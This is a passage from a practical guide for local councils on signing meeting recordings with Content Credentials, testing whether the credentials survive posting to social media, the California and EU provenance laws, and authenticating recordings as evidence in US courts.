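A recovered credential shows only that a clip resembles one the council signed. If a forger dubs one sentence into a watermarked council video, the watermark may well survive and lead to the council's genuine credentials. A tool that then displayed only the council's name would make the fake look authentic. The tool should show the original beside the suspicious copy so that people can compare them. The council should also keep its own copy of the database, because a vendor's may disappear when the contract ends.

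### Whose certificate, whose key

For PDFs, the council should use its own certificate. The choice is harder for video. Checking tools show files signed with the vendor's certificate as trusted, but name the vendor as the signer. If the council signs with its own certificate, the tools name the council but will probably show the files only as valid, unless the certificate's issuer is on C2PA's list. A council could offer a checking tool on its website that accepts its certificate, but that helps only people who visit the website, and they can already download the original there. For now, the best option is probably a vendor's listed product with an identity assertion in the council's name, provided the tools residents use will display that assertion.

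C2PA began certifying products in June 2025. By mid-May 2026, it had certified 54 products from 31 companies, and others were waiting. C2PA presents certification as independent assurance, but Golaszewski and colleagues write that it relies largely on what companies report about themselves and that nobody examines the source code or how the product works. A council can partly test a product itself by running an old meeting recording through it and checking the result with another company's tool.

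Staff should be able to sign with the private key but not copy it. A hardware security module, either a device or a cloud service built on one, allows this by signing the data it receives without ever releasing the key.

The council then has to decide who may request a signature. The clerk and a deputy are enough for recordings and minutes. Statements need someone available at weekends and a second person to approve each one, since forged and mistaken statements do harm quickly. Elected members shouldn't have access, because the disputes are usually about them. Recordings and press statements should have separate keys, so that the theft of the press office's key doesn't cast doubt on ten years of meeting recordings. Once a month, somebody outside both offices can compare the signing log with the public register. If a signature has no matching entry, either someone forgot to publish the page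 or someone misused the key.

If someone steals a signing key, the council asks the issuer to revoke the certificate and uses its own timestamps to show which files it signed before the theft. It should also announce the date of the theft on its website, because Golaszewski and colleagues found that some checking tools accept revoked certificates.

Version 2.3 relies on RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, neither of which is post-quantum. Given the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 5 December, a council signing a contract now should require the vendor to move to post-quantum signatures when the specification allows them.

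### Public bodies that already sign

The most prominent public example is DVIDS, the US Defense Department's online library of photographs and video, which displays Content Credentials with its images. C2PA recommends it as a model for letting the public click on a picture and see its provenance, but doesn't report how many visitors do so or whether this has helped anyone identify a fake. C2PA expects that most people won't recognise the Content Credentials icon, and tells publishers to explain it in plain words nearby.

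Golaszewski and colleagues tested an image from a pilot run by the Arizona Secretary of State's office, which oversees the state's elections. The image's credentials had passed validation in January 2025. A year later they failed in two widely used tools, even though nobody had changed the file. The researchers attribute the failure partly to expired certificates. American law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months, so an election office that relied on credentials like these could see them fail while it was still required to keep the record.

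## Test whether signatures survive posting and can be trusted

The Arizona image stopped passing checks although nobody had changed the file. Signatures on social media clips are at greater risk because the platforms process uploads. Many residents will see a council's video there and never visit its website, so the council should test what posting does to its signature before telling residents to look for one.

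### A test that a clerk can run

1. Record thirty seconds in the empty chamber, with someone reading out the date and the words "test clip". Sign the file exactly as the council signs its meeting clips, and keep an unsigned copy.
2. Check the signed file with two tools from different companies and write down what each one reports. If they already disagree, the platform isn't to blame.
3. Post both copies to every platform the council uses, with the default settings, once from a phone and once from a computer.
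4. Look at each post from a resident's account. Note every label, its exact words, and how many taps it takes to reach it.
5. Download each post in whatever way the platform offers residents, and check the copy with the same two tools.
6. Log the date, platform, device, labels and results, and save screenshots.

For five platforms, this makes 20 posts. The unsigned copy is a control. If it gets the same label as the signed one, the label doesn't come from the signature. If a platform has no download button, the clerk should log that too, because residents can't check the file either.

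| What the clerk finds | Probable cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No credentials in the downloaded copy | The platform removed them | Link every post to the permanent page on the council's register |
| Credentials that don't match the file | The platform recompressed the video and left the old credentials in it | Post unsigned copies there, because a checking tool will report the genuine clip as altered |
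| Valid credentials, but no label on the post | The platform keeps the data without showing it | Link to the permanent page and explain there how to check |
| Valid credentials and a label naming the council | The platform supports them properly | Show residents what the label looks like |

Recompression also breaks the hash inside the credentials, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out, so a platform that recompresses a file can't preserve a useful signature just by leaving the credentials in place. It has to add a signed step of its own, or store the original credentials elsewhere and show them beside the post.

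The clerk should repeat the test every six months and whenever a platform announces a change. Early January 2027 is a good time for the next one, because a California law on platforms takes effect on January 1.

### What published tests found

In October 2025 Washington Post reporters made a clip with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that its credentials included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". They posted it to eight large platforms using the default settings, and all eight removed the credentials (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). Only YouTube warned viewers, with the words "Altered or synthetic content" in the description, where people see them only if they click through.

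Google told the newspaper that adoption would take time. Andrew Jenks, C2PA's chair, said that users must have access to information about how content was made and that the industry had to keep improving its approach. Several of the companies whose platforms failed the test sit on C2PA's steering committee.

This was one clip from one AI company, so it is weak evidence of how often platforms label AI content. Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test the same month. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts of AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about 33 per cent.

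In March 2026 (IPTC, 2026), Indicator retested the same five platforms with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent of the items, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved since October.

Whether an item got a label depended on how the tester had made it, which device he used to upload it, and where he posted it. This is why the clerk's test includes both a phone and a computer. IPTC notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything that came from OpenAI's models. But Meta did not seem to add credentials to what people made on its meta.ai site, so other platforms had less to read. Some of the poor figures are therefore due to AI companies not adding credentials.

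These tests didn't measure whether a genuine signed recording keeps its signature, which is what a council needs to know. The Post's finding about removal probably applies to genuine recordings too, since a platform that strips the credentials from an AI clip has little reason to treat a council's clip differently. The labelling rates are much less useful here. A platform can read the credentials at upload, add a label and then discard them, so the rates could rise to 100 per cent while residents still download files without credentials.

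YouTube has offered something closer to what councils want. PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024) describes a "Captured with a camera" notice that appears under "How this content was made" in the expanded description of videos from supported cameras, software or apps. In step 4, the clerk should look for this notice and check whether it appears on a captioned clip as well as an unedited one.

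### Credentials that people miss or misread

If a platform keeps the credentials but hides them behind two taps, few residents will find them. Those who do may draw the wrong conclusion, because the label "Altered or synthetic content" could describe either an invented meeting or a real one with an AI-translated soundtrack.

Labels work in some conditions. The Post cites research by Arosha Bandara of the Open University and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo, who found that labelling content as AI-generated was effective at telling people it was fake. Labels cause problems when most items have none. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) quotes a legislator whose bill would amend the state's labelling law. He warned that visible labels imply "that unlabeled content is authentic and labeled content is suspect", whether or not either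 is true.

Once residents learn that the council signs its genuine recordings, they may mistake unsigned clips for fakes, including every recording the council made before it began signing. The committee describes California's plan as labelling all AI content "fake" and a significant portion of real content "real". Old recordings, phone videos from the public benches, and fakes from tools that add no marks would still have no label.

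A council can limit the damage by publishing the date it began signing and a list of what it signs, and repeating both wherever it explains the icon. It should also never cite a missing signature as its only reason for calling a clip false.

### Signatures on false content

Signing software signs whatever it receives, so if someone feeds it a fake video stream, it will add a valid signature and make the fake look more reliable. *Signing Right Away* (2025) calls this "garbage in, gospel out." The paper rates software signing high for protecting the provenance data but gives it no credit for establishing where the picture came from.

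A camera that signs images when it takes them leaves less room for this, but a flaw in the camera can undo the advantage. Nikon added credentials to its Z6III in an update on 27 August 2025. By 4 September the company had confirmed a fault, after the photographer Adam Horshack showed that one of the camera's functions could make it sign an image it hadn't taken. Golaszewski and colleagues report that he got the camera to sign an AI-generated image.

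Nikon suspended the service, then emailed registered users to say that it would revoke all the certificates it had issued, as Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* reported. This was the right response, but a tool that honours the revocation may now reject honest photographers' genuine pictures too. heise online's *Photo news* noted that other checking sites went on accepting the false images, so Nikon could not solve the problem alone. Months after the revocation in November, Golaszewski and colleagues still found one of Adobe's tools reporting the signed AI image as valid. Another tool marked it invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

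Even if a camera works perfectly, its signature can't show whether a scene was staged. If actors perform a fake council meeting in a hired hall, the credentials will correctly show that a camera recorded it on that date. If someone claims that a real meeting was staged, the council can answer with its custody log and the people who were in the room, neither of which depends on the signature.

### How far to trust the checking tools

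Golaszewski and colleagues published the first formal mathematical analysis of C2PA's core protocols in April 2026. C2PA promises that a checking tool can detect both tampering with the credentials and changes to the parts of the file that the credentials protect. The researchers assessed these two promises and three goals of their own, including that certified tools should agree with each other, and concluded that C2PA met none of the five.

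The conclusion is harsher for a council than it sounds, because much of it depends on what happens after someone obtains a signing key. C2PA makes checking for revoked certificates optional, so a forger with a stolen key may go undetected, and then all the other guarantees fail too. A forger without a key still breaks the hash by changing the picture or sound.

The researchers also exploited the parts of a file that software may leave out of the hash. They changed the location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which left location data unprotected, and a checking tool displayed the false location without a warning. This hardly matters for a meeting in the council chamber, but it could matter for a planning officer's photograph of a building site. The officer should record the address and time in the case file and not rely on the phone's data.

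A forger can also make a genuine clip look altered by swapping its credentials for ones that don't match. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes how a tool might catch this by combining the embedded credentials with a watermark and a fingerprint. If the embedded credentials don't match the file but the credentials found through the watermark and the fingerprint do, the tool can report with high confidence that someone replaced the embedded ones. If none of them match, it can report a modified file only with low confidence. A genuine clip that a platform has recompressed would probably get the same low-confidence result, so the method helps most with exact copies.

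Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporated some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their remaining concerns. C2PA states that its design does not protect against someone removing the credentials completely.

The researchers advise against relying on C2PA yet for high-stakes uses such as legal evidence and journalism. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Content Credentials* (2025) encourages organisations to start now with common uses, even though some edge cases are unresolved. A council can follow both by signing clips as an extra, while still publishing the original and keeping its own hash and timestamp. Signing costs little if the vendor's product already does it.

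### The privacy objection

Credentials can reveal who made a file and where. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kate Kaye and Pam Dixon, 2025) treats them as a new source of data for companies to store and use, and traces their links to identity systems and outside databases.

C2PA responds that adoption is voluntary and that people can remove sensitive details. Its specification lets software redact assertions, and it leaves some areas of a file unprotected partly so that someone can later delete a location without breaking the signature. Those unprotected areas also let the researchers insert a false location. C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy, because asking an issuer about a certificate reveals that someone is looking at the file. Golaszewski and colleagues think both trade-offs are unnecessary. They suggest using extra signatures to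 handle redactions and downloadable lists to check for revoked certificates. The lists reveal less about the person checking, but C2PA forbids them.

Even though signing is voluntary, a resident who films a councillor misbehaving will be under pressure to sign the clip if people come to distrust unsigned video, and signing might reveal her identity. A council can help by stating that it will consider unsigned recordings from the public on their merits.

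The council has no reason to hide that it published its own files, but it should leave out the names of individual staff and any location recorded by a phone at a councillor's home. California now requires AI companies' checking tools to warn users that personal information in an exported file becomes part of its "permanent digital footprint" and can't be retracted from copies in circulation, which is also true of files that clerks publish.

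### What the law requires of platforms and AI makers

Two sets of rules matter most here, and some of their duties begin only in the next few weeks.

| Date | Where | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Those who publish AI content | Label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest |
| 30 September 2026 | California | Makers of any generative AI system open to the public there | Put hidden marks in images, audio and video, and offer a free checking tool |
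| 2 December 2026 | EU | Makers of systems on the market before August | Add machine-readable marks |
| 1 January 2027 | California | Large online platforms | Detect and show provenance data, and not knowingly strip it |
| 2 February 2027 | EU | Makers | Provide a shared way to detect watermarks |
| 1 January 2028 | California | Makers of cameras and other recording devices | Meet separate duties for their devices |

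California has amended its 2024 AI Transparency Act several times, most recently with two acts on 30 September 2026. One of them, SB 1000, applies to AI makers and took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the Transparency Act previously covered only systems with more than a million monthly users and now covers any that the public in California can use. Makers must include a hidden mark that gives the company's name, the system and its version, the date, and a unique identifier, and that is "extraordinarily difficult to remove". They no longer have to offer users a visible label.

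These duties cover images, audio and video but not text. An AI-made picture of a fake council announcement on headed paper should therefore carry a mark, but the same announcement pasted as text would not.

The other act, AB 2713, rewrote platforms' duties. A platform must detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, show users whether the data identifies the content as AI-made or camera-made, and let them inspect it, which it can do by linking to another website (CalMatters, 2026). It must not knowingly strip the data or a digital signature, "to the extent technically feasible". Under SB 1000, large platforms include social media, file-sharing, mass messaging and search services with more than two million unique monthly users (CalMatters, 2026).

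Platforms may not have to display who signed a piece of content. The act requires information sufficient to identify the content's authenticity, origin or history. Its list of examples includes the name of the AI system or device and whether a digital signature exists, but not the name of the signer. A city could argue that "origin" covers the signer. A platform could answer that showing "digitally signed" is enough, and residents then could not tell the council's signature from anyone else's.

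TechInformed reports that the attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can go to court to seek a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately. A city that runs the posting test in January and finds its credentials missing would have dated evidence for its attorney. The platform could still say that keeping the data wasn't feasible or that it didn't know, but it would be harder to claim ignorance if the city had sent it the results and tested again a month later.

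Article 50 of the EU's AI Act does not put the main burden on platforms. According to the law firm Reed Smith's (2026) summary of the European Commission's final guidelines of 20 July 2026, a platform that only distributes other people's content, with no authority over the AI that made it, does not have to label that content. The guidelines strongly encourage platforms to help with labelling, but Article 50 does not give a French council the right that a Californian city will have to object when a platform removes its signature.

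The duty to label a deepfake falls on whoever used the AI to make it. A lighter rule covers satire and other creative work, but the guidelines interpret it strictly, and the full duty applies if a work is partly informative. If a councillor in an EU country made a video like the Gloucester one, made "to recreate the mayor's refusal", he would probably have to label it clearly. Images, audio and video from before 2 August 2026 need no label, so a forger could try to backdate a clip. A timestamp from the real date would help only if someone had requested one.

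EU councils must also follow the rules when they use AI themselves. AI-generated text on matters of public interest needs a label unless it falls under an exception for text under editorial control. Minutes that a clerk checks and takes responsibility for probably qualify, but automatic notices that go straight to the website probably don't. Companies that break the transparency rules face fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover, according to *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026).

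The Commission has also published a voluntary code of practice, and companies that sign it can expect regulators to focus on whether they follow it. The code should make marks more consistent across the large AI companies, but it won't affect a forger who uses a tool that adds none. When the Post ran its test, the version of Sora for software developers added neither credentials nor a visible watermark, and websites were already removing the watermark from ordinary clips.

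### Credentials in courts and elections

It is unclear whether any court or election authority has yet relied on Content Credentials to settle a dispute. Older evidence, such as paper forms and server logs, mattered in Kenya, Malawi and Venezuela, and ordinary footage exposed the White House's altered photograph.

Arizona's pilot is the clearest example of an election office trying the system. In a dispute over a forged results announcement, the office would have had to explain why its own genuine picture no longer verified. An election office that wants to use credentials should recheck every signed file whenever it runs fixity checks and publish plain hashes that do not expire.

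A lawyer who offers a signed recording in court should expect to explain the technology from the beginning and to face an opponent who has read the Nikon story. It is safer to rely mainly on the clerk's testimony, the custody log and the published hash, and to offer the credentials as support.

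## Get a public record admitted in court

A city that offers a council recording in an American court has to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, whether or not the judge is convinced. The testimony of a clerk who attended the meeting will usually do.

Rule 901(a) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (House Judiciary Committee, 2025) requires only enough evidence "to support a finding" that an exhibit is genuine. Rule 104(b) uses the same test whenever the relevance of evidence depends on some other fact. In *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court read Rule 104(b) to mean that the judge asks only whether a jury could reasonably find that fact more likely than not. A judge who thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a recording is genuine should therefore admit it if a reasonable juror could put the chance above 50 per cent. The opponent can still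 challenge the recording in front of the jury.

Judges apply a stricter test to most other objections. For example, when a party argues that a hearsay exception applies, the judge must be personally persuaded that the evidence more likely than not meets its conditions. So a judge may use both tests on the same recording in one hearing.

The low threshold also helps anyone who offers a forgery against a city. Under Rule 901(b)(5), a person who knows a councillor's voice can identify it on a recording, and a good clone could fool that witness into honest but mistaken testimony. (Federal rule-makers are holding a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for this problem.)

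These are all federal rules, but many disputes about council meetings go to state courts, which have their own. Most states model theirs on the federal rules, but the wording can differ, and a federal amendment doesn't automatically change state rules.

### Eight routes

A city can use one or more of these routes. The first three normally need a live witness, and the others use documents instead.

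| Route | Rule | What it costs | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A witness who was there | 901(b)(1) | The clerk's day in court | Passages she doesn't remember well |
| Proof that the record comes from the office that keeps it | 901(b)(7) | A witness from the office, who need not have attended | What happened to the file while the office held it |
| Proof of a process that gives accurate results | 901(b)(9) | Someone who can explain the recorder, perhaps an expert | Whether anyone edited the file afterwards |
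| Sealed and signed document | 902(1) | A seal and a signature | Whether the contents are accurate |
| Certified copy | 902(4) | A certificate from the custodian | Whether the office's own version is accurate |
| Official publication | 902(5) | Almost nothing | Whether the published version matches the master file |
| Certified machine output | 902(13) | A detailed certificate and early notice | Whether the output is correct |
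| Certified hash match | 902(14) | A certificate, early notice and a hash of the original | Anything that happened before the first hash |

A record that meets any of the five routes under Rule 902 is self-authenticating, so the court can accept it as genuine without a live witness. Some routes have few requirements. Under Rule 902(1), for example, a document needs only a seal "purporting to be" that of a state or one of its political subdivisions and a signature purporting to execute or attest it. The fake Mississippi advisory had state seals and a fabricated signature, so it might have qualified on its face. The state would then have had to prove to the judge or jury that it was a forgery.

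Rule 902(5) covers any publication that purports to come from a public authority. In *Williams v. Long* (2008), a federal court in Maryland applied it to printouts from the state judiciary's website. A recording on a city's own .gov site has a good claim to the same treatment. The claim is weaker for a copy on a video platform, where anyone can open an account in the city's name.

The last two routes date from 2017. The federal rules committee explained in notes reprinted in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* that parties often paid for a witness to authenticate electronic evidence, only for the other side to concede the point or not challenge the testimony. A certificate lets both sides find out before trial whether authenticity is really in dispute.

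In a federal civil case, an even cheaper option is for the city to ask the other side in writing to admit that the recording is genuine. If they don't answer within 30 days, the court normally treats the point as admitted.

### A resident sues over a remark

At the invented meeting of 6 October 2026 from earlier, a resident, Dunn, criticised the council from the public lectern. He is now suing the city and Councillor Hale in federal court, claiming she threatened him with the words "Keep talking and you won't get your permit." The city says her words were "Keep talking, we have time. You won't get your permit tonight, because it isn't on the agenda." The city wants the jury to hear the recording, so Reyes, the clerk, signs this certificate.

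> *Certificate of the custodian of records*
>
> 1. I am the city clerk. My office records every council meeting and keeps the recordings, and I am authorised to certify copies of them.
> 2. The recorder in the council chamber takes sound from the microphones and pictures from the cameras, and writes them to one file as the meeting happens. I have operated it since January 2024. Before this meeting I checked its clock, made a test recording and played it back, and the sound and picture were correct.
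> 3. I attended the whole meeting on 6 October 2026. I started the recorder at 18:55 and stopped it at 21:40. At 21:46 I exported the file without converting it.
> 4. I computed the file's SHA-256 hash, which was 4f9c… [all 64 characters]. The attached timestamp shows that this hash existed at 21:51 that evening.
> 5. On 8 March 2027 I copied the file from my office's server to the drive marked Exhibit 7. I computed the hash of the copy, and it was identical to the hash in paragraph 4.
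> 6. Exhibit 7 is a correct and complete copy of the recording that my office keeps.
>
> I declare under penalty of perjury that the foregoing is true and correct. Executed on 8 March 2027.
>
> [Signature and city seal]

Paragraphs 1 and 6 make the exhibit a certified copy under Rule 902(4). Paragraph 2 describes the recording system for Rule 902(13), and paragraphs 4 and 5 give the hash match for Rule 902(14). Paragraph 3 contains the testimony Reyes would give if called as a witness. If the judge finds one part inadequate, the city can still rely on the others. Federal law accepts a declaration signed under penalty of perjury in place of a sworn statement, so Reyes doesn't need a notary.

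The detail in paragraph 2 matters because a certificate must contain enough information to authenticate the item if the same person gave it as testimony in court. "This is a true recording of the meeting" would probably be too little. In LexBlog's example, a certificate for a computer's record that someone plugged in a USB drive would have to describe how the operating system logs such connections, why the result is accurate, and how the printout reflects what the computer stored. A Rule 902(13) certificate follows the same procedure as one for ordinary business records, but it can be simpler because it doesn't need to show that the record meets the business-records test, as Joseph explains in *Self Authentication of Electronic Evidence*.

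The city also has to give Dunn reasonable written notice before trial and let him inspect the recording and the certificate. The rules don't set a number of days, but the committee's notes warn that a challenger may need time to hire a forensic expert. If the trial is in June, notice in March is sensible. If the city waited until a week before trial, Dunn could argue that the notice was unfair.

The certificate's only evidence about the eleven minutes between the end of the meeting and the timestamp is Reyes's statement that she exported the file without changing it. Dunn's lawyer can ask the judge to make Reyes available for questions about those minutes, so the city should keep her available even if it expects the certificate to be enough.

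In a criminal case, the defendant's right to confront witnesses limits the use of certificates as evidence. In *Melendez-Diaz*, the Supreme Court accepted that a clerk may certify a copy of an existing record, but may not create a new record to use as evidence against the defendant. Paragraphs 5 and 6 look safe under this distinction. It is less certain that a prosecutor could use paragraph 2 to prove that the recorder worked properly, so a prosecutor who needs to prove this should call Reyes to testify.

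### Hearsay: what the words can prove

Once the judge accepts the recording as authentic, Dunn or the city can object that the words on it are hearsay. Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers as evidence that the statement is true. Under the federal definition only a person can make a statement, so the camera's pictures aren't hearsay, but the speech on the recording may be.

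Hale's remark isn't hearsay if the question is only whether she said it. Dunn claims that her words were a threat, and a threat does harm whether or not it is accurate. Even if the remark's truth mattered, Dunn could use it against the city under Rule 801(d)(2), because Hale made it as the city's official on a matter within her role. The city can't use that rule to admit its own official's words, so it needs evidence other than Hale's remark to prove that the permit wasn't on the agenda.

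Federal Rule of Evidence 803(8) exempts records of a public office's activities from the hearsay ban. A certified agenda can therefore prove which items were listed on it, and certified minutes can prove how the council voted. The exception does not apply if the opponent shows that the source or the circumstances make the record untrustworthy, for example because a clerk quietly changed the minutes afterwards.

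The exception doesn't cover everything people say at a meeting. If a resident says that a developer bribed the planning officer, the recording proves that he made the accusation but not that it's true, because under Rule 805 each layer of hearsay needs its own exception, and the accusation has none.

Rule 803(10) can help a city expose a forged document by letting it prove that a record doesn't exist, through testimony or a certificate that a diligent search didn't find it. The same evidence can prove that an event didn't happen, if the office regularly kept records of events of that kind. A city that keeps a complete register of its statements could certify that a forged statement isn't in it. In a criminal case, a prosecutor who intends to use such a certificate must give written notice at least 14 days before trial.

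### Which copy to offer

Rule 1002 requires a party to produce the original recording to prove its contents, but the exceptions are broad. Under Rule 1005, the city can prove an official record with a copy that the custodian has certified as correct or that a witness has compared with the original. Reyes's certificate therefore also overcomes an objection that the city hasn't produced the original.

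The city should not offer the access copy from the video platform. Chen added captions to it and muted eight seconds, so it doesn't accurately reproduce the original. The muted passage has nothing to do with Dunn, but the gap would give his lawyer a reason to ask what else is missing.

If the city had deleted the recording after 30 days, as California law allows, Rule 1004 would let either side prove what was said in other ways, such as a resident's phone video or testimony from people who were in the room, unless the party offering that evidence had destroyed the original in bad faith. Deleting on a published schedule is unlikely to count as bad faith. The city would have a much harder time defending a deletion made after Dunn complained.

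Dunn may have his own phone clip, which stops just after "you won't get your permit". If he plays it, Rule 106 lets the city have the rest of the remark played at the same time, even over a hearsay objection. If the two recordings differ in wording, the judge will probably admit both, and the jury will decide which to believe.

### Reliability, and the 901(b)(9) cases

An authentic record can still be wrong. The committee's notes give the example of a spreadsheet, where authentication shows only that the computer produced it. Nobody is likely to dispute that a working camera records what is in front of it. But suppose Hale mumbled, and the city offers AI-enhanced audio or an automatic transcript that has the word "tonight". A certificate can show that the software produced this output, but not that Hale said "tonight".

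Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) sets out a possible Rule 707 for such cases. AI output offered without an expert would have to meet the standard for expert testimony if a human would have to qualify as an expert to give the same opinion. Under the draft, a Rule 902(13) certificate wouldn't be enough. The committee has put off publishing its latest version for comment until it has heard from technical experts, and the rule can't take effect before December 2029. Meanwhile, the city should play the original sound so jurors can hear it for themselves.

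Rule 901(b)(9) awkwardly mixes authenticity with reliability. It authenticates an item through evidence that a process or system "produces an accurate result", which is more than the other routes in Rule 901 demand. Law professor Edward Imwinkelried has called for its repeal. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, who drafts its proposals, agreed that the wording is a poor fit but worried about losing a way to authenticate simple machine output, such as readings from electric scales.

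*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* (2026), an essay in the *Texas Law Review*'s online edition, tested that worry against court decisions. It found only 19 federal opinions on the rule issued between 1 January 2020 and 1 April 2026 in the two main commercial databases.

| What the opinions had in common | Number out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Civil cases | 12 |
| Criminal cases | 7 |
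| Court found the evidence admissible, or potentially so | 12 |
| Evidence excluded, or should have been | 7 |
| Court also mentioned a witness with knowledge, 901(b)(1) | 13 |
| Court also mentioned a certificate under 902(11)–(14) | 5 |
| Proponent actually relied on 901(b)(9) | 2 |

Almost all the cases concerned phones, computers, GPS data and similar electronic records, and none involved scales or blood pressure monitors. In eight cases the opponent raised the rule, often to argue that the proponent should have met its stricter test. Courts still found the evidence admissible, or potentially admissible, in 10 of the 17 cases where the proponent hadn't relied on the rule.

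Several of the exclusions involved weak certificates. In *Magee v. Noe* (2023), a federal court in Mississippi held that records of a UPS truck's movements were not self-authenticating because the certificates didn't address whether the system was accurate. In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), a New York court refused to approve spreadsheets of encrypted messages in advance because the government's certificate did nothing to establish their "origins or reliability". AI had allegedly decrypted and organised those messages, and this was the only one of the 19 cases in which AI helped to create the evidence.

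Witnesses who explained less about the technology were sometimes more successful. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a federal appeals court accepted testimony about an Apple AirTag that a woman had used to track missing mail, though the witness didn't know how the device worked. Testimony from a witness with knowledge was enough for authentication.

The sample is small and leaves out every case in which nobody objected or the judge ruled without a written opinion, so it can't show how often certificates fail. But it suggests that a city should lead with the clerk who attended the meeting and the certified copy. A city that relies only on how the recorder works takes on a heavier burden than necessary. Reyes should still describe her test recording, because an opponent may dispute accuracy anyway.

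The essay concludes that Rule 901(b)(9) should stay for now. Since the revised Rule 707 would cover only AI, repealing 901(b)(9) could leave other computer-generated evidence with no check on its accuracy.

### Amendments open for comment

The Judicial Conference of the United States' *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026) would change two of the rules in this section. Comments close on 15 February 2027. Anyone who wants to speak at the online hearing on 11 January 2027 has to ask by 8 December 2026. The changes could take effect on 1 December 2028 at the earliest.

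The amendment to Rule 104(a) would state that the more-likely-than-not standard applies to preliminary questions unless another rule provides otherwise. The amendment to Rule 104(b) would drop the special category for evidence whose relevance depends on another fact. The test for all evidence would be whether a jury could reasonably find it relevant. Berman (2026), in *My Old Friend, “Conditional Relevance,” May Not Be Dead*, reads this as the end of a concept that dates to 1972. He notes that Maryland's rule resembles the current federal text, so state and federal courts there could end up using differently worded rules.

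Little would change for a city that needs to authenticate a recording. The draft note lists Rule 901 among the rules that keep the lower standard, on the view that jurors can decide such questions as well as judges can and are unlikely to be misled. That reasoning is less convincing for synthetic media, since jurors may be no better than anyone else at noticing a cloned voice.

The amendment to Rule 902(1) would add federally recognised Indian tribes and nations to the governments, such as cities and counties, whose sealed and signed documents authenticate themselves. Tribal officials often have to travel long distances to vouch for records in person, and the tribes that responded to the committee strongly supported the change. The committee approved it for comment by eight votes to one, with the federal defenders' representative dissenting. The defenders had argued that a certificate under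 Rule 902(11) was already simple enough, that tribal record-keeping may not be uniform, and that tribes generally don't open their records to outsiders. The last point is the strongest, because a defendant who can't inspect the records has little chance of showing that a record is wrong.

### India and Louisiana

In India, a party normally needs a certificate to use a copy of an electronic record in court, whereas in American courts a certificate is an optional way to avoid calling a witness. Section 63 of the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, the evidence act in force since July 2024, requires a certificate each time a party offers such a record. The form has one part for the party or the person in charge of the device and another for an expert. Both parts require the file's hash value and the method used to compute it.

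The Indian form requires a hash in every case, while the American rules leave that choice to the proponent. But a hash computed for the certificate, perhaps two years after the meeting, shows only that the file hasn't changed since then, so an Indian municipality should also attach a hash computed on the night of the meeting. The form lists MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256 as hash methods, and the municipality should choose SHA-256 because the other two are broken.

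Without an exception, a compulsory certificate would also let an office keep an embarrassing recording out of court by refusing to sign a form. In *Arjun Panditrao Khotkar v. Kailash Kushanrao Gorantyal* (2020), an election dispute under the previous act, the challengers wanted to use official video to prove that a candidate had filed his nomination papers late. Election officials held the recordings and would not supply the certificate. The Supreme Court of India held that the certificate was mandatory for copies, but excused the challengers because they had done everything they could to get it.

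Louisiana's Act 250 of 2025 amended the state's Code of Civil Procedure to require attorneys to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it. A lawyer who knew or should have known that an item was false or artificially manipulated breaks the rule by offering it without disclosing that, and the court can punish the violation as contempt.

The Louisiana duty applies before a judge sees the evidence, so it may stop some forgeries that would pass the low threshold for admission. But "reasonable diligence" is vague. A lawyer whose client gives her a convincing phone clip may have no practical way to test it beyond asking where it came from and requesting the original file. A city attorney is better placed because she can read the custody log, recompute the hash and watch the passage before she offers the recording. She should note the date of each check in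 case someone later asks what she did.

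## Handle a claim that an exhibit is fake

In an American court, someone who thinks an exhibit is fake can ask the judge to exclude it because no reasonable jury could find it genuine. If that fails, they can argue to the jury that it is fake. The request to the judge is usually weak, since a single witness who recognises a voice can defeat it. Federal rule-makers have drafted a Rule 901(c) that would strengthen the request, but only for opponents who bring some evidence.

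The draft is not in force and may never be. It still matters to a city lawyer because a judge on New York's highest court has pointed to it as a model, and its two steps offer a sensible order for preparing for a dispute.

### The two steps

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) printed the text in the agenda book for its May meeting.

1. An opponent who says that generative AI fabricated an item, in whole or in part, must present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". If they only say "it's a deepfake", the ordinary rules apply.
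2. If the opponent does this, the proponent must show the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. Otherwise the jury never sees it.

(Two summaries in the committee's papers swap the parties by mistake, one at each step. The draft text has them the right way round.)

The first step uses the same low test that proponents meet now, so the opponent needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find fabrication. The second step depends on what the judge personally believes. A judge who thinks a recording is 40 per cent likely to be genuine can admit it under the present rules, but would have to exclude it once the opponent had met the first step.

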